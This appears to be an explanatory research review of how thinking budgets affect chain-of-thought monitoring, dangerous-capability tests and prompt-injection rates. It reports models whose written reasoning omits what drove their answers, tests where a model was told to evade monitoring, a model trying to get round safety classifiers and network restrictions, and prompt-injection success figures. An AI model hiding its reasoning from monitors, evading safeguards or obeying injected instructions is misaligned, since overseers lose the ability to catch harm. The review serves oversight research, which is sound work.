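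Difficulty also affects whether the written reasoning influences the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in one step of a correct chain of reasoning and had the model continue from there. On school maths, Gemma-2-9B ignored the error without comment 94.5 per cent of the time and followed it to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error 40.9 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller in a model trained to reason, which followed planted errors less often overall. If a model can answer an easy question without relying on its written reasoning, a longer chain gives an overseer more to read but may reveal little about how the model reached its answer.

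Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that chains can be untrustworthy even on hard tasks, where the model needs them. They asked Qwen3-8B to diagnose thyroid conditions and looked at cases where it had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. They then removed one fact at a time from the patient's record to see how the diagnosis changed. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses, but the chains almost never presented it as a reason.

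A model can need its chain of thought for one part of a task, such as interpreting laboratory values, while another fact affects the result without appearing in the reasoning. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when the behaviour of concern itself requires many consecutive reasoning steps. A long plan to cheat would fit that description better than a slight bias in a diagnosis. However, they tested only harmless behaviour, in models with at most 31 billion parameters.

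### Training for shorter chains

If length itself helped a monitor, training a model to write less should make it harder to monitor. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three training methods on three open models of four to eight billion parameters. One method cut off answers at a fixed limit, one gave the model a target length in the prompt, and one rewarded answers that were shorter than others to the same question.

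The models mostly remained monitorable after training shortened their chains of thought. On a test of sycophancy, no trained model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, even with chains up to 70 per cent shorter. A model can mention in one sentence that a user's political views affected its advice, and the shortest chains usually still included that sentence.

The results were worse on medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with the smallest target, 512 tokens, lost more than 0.2. One of them, Qwen3-4B, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some shortened chains no longer mentioned the cue. Others mentioned it but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds.

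The drop depended on how far training had shortened a model's usual chain, not on how long the chain was afterwards. Olmo3-7B with the smallest target still wrote longer chains than one of the trained versions of Qwen3-8B, but it scored 0.49 and the Qwen model scored 0.83. So a company can't set one minimum length that makes every model's reasoning safe to rely on, and has to compare each model with its own earlier version.

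Faithfulness suffered more often. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it by asking other models to predict a model's answer to a similar question, with and without reading that model's original chain. In 11 of 15 cases, the chain improved these predictions significantly less after training, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. For example, Olmo's chains still named blood glucose as the main risk factor for diabetes, but Olmo's own predictions followed glucose less reliably than before.

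Allowing longer responses during training doesn't guarantee better oversight either. Xiong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths with three limits on response length. Average monitorability fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, while performance improved slightly. They suggest that long responses in training encourage diffuse or repetitive reasoning.

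These studies changed the model, while OpenAI changed the effort setting on a model it had already trained. Together, the results suggest that an existing model is usually easier to monitor when it thinks for longer, but that a model trained to write long chains isn't necessarily easier to monitor than one trained to write shorter ones. The damage from shortening chains may be repairable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report recovering some monitorability in a model with compressed chains by rewarding chains that were informative about the model's output.

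### What longer thinking is worth to the overseer

Under the value-of-computation formula, thinking that can't change the model's answer is worth nothing. An overseer changes that calculation, because the reasoning can also affect the overseer's decision to let the run continue or stop it. The value of longer reasoning to the overseer, per run, is:

value = h · H · (d₁ − d₀) − (1 − h) · F · (f₁ − f₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

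- h is the share of runs that would do harm, and H is the size of that harm.
- d₀ and d₁ are the shares of harmful runs that the monitor catches with short and long reasoning.
- f₀ and f₁ are the shares of harmless runs that it flags by mistake, and F is the cost of each false alarm.
- c₀ and c₁ are the costs of the short and long reasoning, including the monitor's time to read it.

Suppose 1 per cent of runs would each cause 100 units of harm, and longer reasoning raises the share of these runs that a monitor catches from 50 to 80 per cent. The longer reasoning is then worth 0.01 × 100 × 0.30 = 0.3 units per run, before subtracting costs and false alarms, even if the model's answer stays the same. This assumes the overseer can stop every run the monitor catches before it does harm. If the overseer stops half of them too late, the value falls to 0.15.

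False alarms can cancel this benefit. Suppose each one costs 2 in staff time, and longer reasoning raises the share of harmless runs flagged from 5 to 10 per cent. The extra false alarms cost about 0.1 per run, which reduces the benefit to 0.2. If the share rises to 20 per cent, they cost almost 0.3, and almost none of the benefit is left. A monitor with 80 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms has a respectable g-mean² of 0.72, but in 10,000 runs it would flag 80 harmful ones and 990 harmless ones. The score weights both error rates equally, so an overseer also has to account for how rare harm is.

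The calculation also depends on the stakes. If one unit of harm costs a dollar and tokens cost $20 per million, a benefit of 0.3 would pay for 15,000 extra reasoning tokens per run. If only one run in 10,000 would do harm, the benefit would pay for just 150. It therefore makes sense to concentrate the extra thinking on risky runs. If the riskiest 5 per cent of runs contain 60 per cent of the harm, longer reasoning on those alone provides 0.18 of the 0.3 benefit for about a twentieth of the compute.

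The overseer could also give the extra compute to the monitor. OpenAI found that monitors did better when they reasoned for longer, and that they improved faster when they could read the agent's chain. A company would have to measure whether another thousand tokens helps more in the agent's chain or the monitor's.

More thinking can also change what the model does. With short reasoning, the harm that gets past the monitor averages 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5 per run. If longer reasoning raised the share of harmful runs from 1 to 2.5 per cent, for example because the agent took more actions, the average would still be 0.025 × 100 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the better detection would bring no overall benefit.

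Even a good monitor can't show that a run is safe. If 1 per cent of runs are harmful, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of harmless runs, about 0.2 per cent of unflagged runs are still harmful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from examples of biased and illogical reasoning, and recommends using chains of thought to identify unreliable outputs rather than to certify that an output is correct.

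The person who chooses the effort setting may have no reason to consider the benefit to oversight. A user pays and waits for longer thinking, but when the provider hides the chain of thought, only the provider can monitor it. Length penalties in training also don't account for this benefit.

### When there is no chain to read

When a model skips reasoning, an overseer can see only its actions, its final output and any tool results. In the Claude Code sessions where turns without reasoning contained invented details, an overseer could see the wrong version number but not whether the model had looked it up or guessed. Checking the number against an outside source would catch the mistake. A hidden motive is harder to catch that way, which is one reason monitors do much better when they can read the model's chain of thought.

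An empty chain is less worrying if the model can do only simple things without writing its reasoning down, but that assumption is becoming less safe. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that better base models and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without a chain, and predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and calls for every frontier company to publish how long a task its models can do without written reasoning.

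Released models already show signs of this. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns more broadly that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

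OpenAI's original finding about longer chains of thought came from models no newer than GPT-5. Newer models may still reveal more when they think for longer, but if they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, an overseer may learn less from their chains than from older models' chains of the same length.

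## At which thinking budget should a model be tested for safety?

A safety test's result may not hold at a thinking budget other than the one tested. Dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, tend to grow with the budget, so a low-budget test can understate them. Carelessness, however, may be worst at low budgets. In the heat-conduction tests, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges missed the true value far more often at medium effort, its default, than at xhigh, so a tester who ran only xhigh would have missed the problem. Monitors may also catch less at low effort because they have shorter chains of thought to read.

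An agent usually has a token cap as well as an effort setting. The cap limits the total tokens across all the agent's steps, including the files and results it reads. Most research on dangerous capabilities varies the cap, while companies' tests of behaviour more often compare a model with thinking on and off.

### How capability grows with the token cap

AISI tests hacking skills with tasks in which an agent must break into a system and find hidden text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports results from tests it ran with the security company Irregular. Agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

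AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30 per cent with 50 million. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, it adds about 5.4. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 20 per cent. This model would reach 20 per cent at about 14 million tokens, but a test capped at 2 million would show only 5 per cent. An attacker could afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs at the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

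AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such results into time horizons. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that it has an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the best recent models, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the past year's upward trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger cap.

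In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds outside hacking. They gave six models much larger caps than testers normally use and kept effort fixed at a high level.

| Test | Usual cap (tokens) | Extended cap | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
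| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (terminal tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual caps are already large. HealthBench's usual cap is small, but all six models still levelled off within it. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems.

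They also analysed AISI's hacking data and found all ten models still improving at 50 million tokens. But their threshold for "still improving" is low, since a curve only has to rise by one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points per doubling.

The scoring also favours large budgets. On the five tests in the table, a model could submit up to 999 answers and keep its best score, and in half the runs it received each answer's score. This scoring suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but not medical questions, because a patient can't check answers this way.

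### Do the curves level off?

In some tests, a larger token budget adds little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a cap of 5 million tokens offered almost no benefit over 2.5 million on hacking tasks. On the tasks the models could solve, progress slowed markedly after 150,000 tokens. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's results, because AISI says that many models used to level off quickly and that this began to change with models released around November 2025. A cap that was high enough for one generation of models may therefore be too low for the next.

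Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks need more tokens anyway, just as a longer program takes more tokens to write. This explains part of the rise. AISI's data fit this explanation, since the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, but the gain from letting them finish doesn't show that thinking harder at each step makes a model more dangerous.

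More tokens may also help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on a set of offensive hacking tasks rose with spending. On a defensive test, where agents investigate security incidents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while spending less than some other models. But the defensive result compares different models, so any one of them might still do better with a larger budget.

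If a model's score hasn't levelled off as its thinking budget grows, a tester needs another reason to stop. METR (2026), a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, notes that testers often report the score at the plateau, which is undefined if there is no plateau. It describes the alternative of reporting the budget a model needs to reach a fixed score. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, suggests letting an agent continue until its score levels off or it has cost more than a person would.

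Even after a model's score plateaus in one long run, many shorter attempts can keep raising it, as joelbkr notes. McFadyen and colleagues calculated that on Humanity's Last Exam, one attempt with the full 5 million tokens solved 42 per cent of the questions, while ten attempts sharing the same total solved 61 per cent, counting a question as solved if any attempt was right.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time under a low cap, $10 and 30 per cent under a medium cap, and $20 and 32 per cent under a high cap. The costs per success are $40, about $33 and about $63. An attacker with many similar targets would choose the medium cap, but one who cares about a single target might pay for the high one. For misuse, the tester should set the cap by what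 a plausible attacker could afford, even if the success rate is still rising at that point.

### Thinking and malicious instructions

A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as an email that tells the agent to forward private messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how often such attacks succeeded with and without thinking. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched off.

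| Model | Thinking | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | on | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | on | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | on | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |

Thinking cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by more than half in coding, but nearly doubled them in the browser. These differences are probably real. At least one attack succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with thinking and 38 without, and in 81 of 129 browser scenarios with thinking and 60 without. The cause is unclear, because the attacks differed as well as the setting. An automated attacker trained against earlier models produced the coding attacks, while professional testers wrote the browser ones. For Opus 5, the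 differences are too small to show whether thinking helps or hurts.

Thinking made Opus 4.8 safer in coding tests but not in the browser, so a developer who tested it only on coding would have drawn the wrong conclusion about browser use. In the browser, safeguards matter far more than whether the model is thinking. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, attackers succeeded in 0.08 per cent of browser attempts, with or without thinking.

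The same card uses different settings for other tests. Thinking was on for every model in the comparison with rival companies' models and off for every model in the social bias test. On malicious requests to an agent that operates a computer, Opus 5 refused 93.75 per cent, averaged across results with and without thinking. Claude Mythos 5's 85.71 per cent comes only from runs with thinking, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. An average can also hide a large difference between settings. A model that refused 97.5 per cent of requests with thinking and 90 per cent without would average 93.75 per cent, but it would comply with four times as many harmful requests when thinking was off.

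Comparing thinking with no thinking also leaves most of the effort scale untested. Many newer models no longer let developers turn thinking off, so their users choose between low and high effort. The card's key findings on alignment say that reckless behaviour fell significantly with Opus 5, but they compare models rather than effort levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that this model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious agent requests of those tested, but someone who runs it at low effort needs to know the rate at that level.

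### Why "high" is not a unit

Companies define their own effort levels, so setting every model to "high" doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair. To represent high effort, McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at xhigh and OpenAI's at high.

Leaving out the effort setting doesn't avoid the choice of thinking budget, because the model then uses its default, and defaults differ between models. Moon argues that a buyer purchases a dated contract, made up of the model version, the effort setting or its absence, the output limit, the prompt and the price. In July 2026 Moon checked what several models did when a request specified neither effort nor thinking. GPT-5.6 ran at medium effort, and Claude Fable 5 ran at high effort with thinking always available. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both ran at high effort, but Opus 4.8 had thinking off and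 Sonnet 5 had adaptive thinking, so a tester who sent both the same request without these settings would have compared a model that didn't think with one that could.

Even a single model can behave differently under the same effort label. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at every effort level on questions that forced it to choose between options. Higher effort made the model more likely to reason at all, but didn't make it reason more deeply when it did. How often the model reasoned also differed considerably between two conditions both labelled maximum effort. The study covers only one model and one style of question, but testers should still report how many reasoning tokens the model used and how often it used none, along with the effort label.

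Labels also go out of date. Moon says testers need to repeat such measurements whenever a company changes its models or settings. A result labelled "default" means high effort for Opus 5 but medium effort for Opus 5.5.

### What it costs to test every level

Suppose a company runs each of 20 safety tests four times at each of five effort levels. That makes 400 runs per model. If a run costs $10, the average for AISI's long hacking runs, the total is $4,000, which a company that trains frontier models can easily afford.

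But splitting 400 runs across five levels leaves only 80 at each, which is too few to detect most differences. If an agent does something reckless in 10 per cent of runs at low effort and 5 per cent at high, the company needs about 430 runs at each level for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing all five levels would then take about 2,150 runs and cost $21,500. These figures assume the runs are independent. If the company repeats tests, it will need more runs, because four repeats of one test provide less information than four different tests.

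Rare behaviour is even harder to detect in tests. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found the model trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it checked. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a set of 400 runs has only a 4 per cent chance of including at least one case. Companies can find such behaviour only by monitoring real use, and they should record the effort level each time.

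Testing token caps takes much less compute than testing effort levels, because a single long run covers all the smaller caps. If an agent solves a task after 12 million tokens, the same run would have failed with a cap of 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way. The method can understate what an agent would do at a low cap, since an agent told about the cap might have used fewer tokens. It doesn't work for effort levels, because a lower setting can change the agent's behaviour from the first step.

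A company could save money by testing only the lowest, default and highest levels, which would take 240 of the 400 runs. This would catch many problems, but the levels in between can differ from all three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally said the model did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Two days later Anthropic corrected this to high effort. A model therefore isn't always most capable at its highest setting.

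### What testers should disclose

AISI asks evaluators to state the limits they set on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early. It says some organisations do this, but the practice isn't consistent. McFadyen and colleagues go further, asking testers to report capability as a curve over inference compute, describe how many answers a model could submit and what feedback it got, and compare models over the same range of budgets. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

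Companies' reports on prompt injection differ in attacks and scoring as well as in budgets. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only one kind of attack route, used known attacks, and gave a score where higher is better. Anthropic's cards cover several routes and report how often attacks succeed, so lower is better. A customer can't compare the two companies' models from these figures.

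A good reason to keep one fixed token cap is that it makes results comparable over time. AISI has used a cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without one, models succeed so often on its shorter tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. That is acceptable for a trend line, but a company deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards should use a much larger budget.

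Full curves have drawbacks too, since they are expensive and show attackers roughly how much they would have to spend. The second drawback seems minor at $10 a run, because an attacker could find out by trying. Neither drawback applies to disclosing the model version, effort level, token cap and average tokens used, which the tester already has. Leaving these out allows a company to report its refusals at one setting and sell the model at another without saying so.

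Regulators face a related problem when they use training compute to decide which models need the strictest rules, because a model trained with less compute can make up some of the difference by thinking for longer. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to do equally well. It concludes that such thresholds still work to some extent, because the gains from inference compute diminish and models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. But a training threshold determines only which models the rules cover, so regulators would still have to specify the inference budgets at which companies must test those models.
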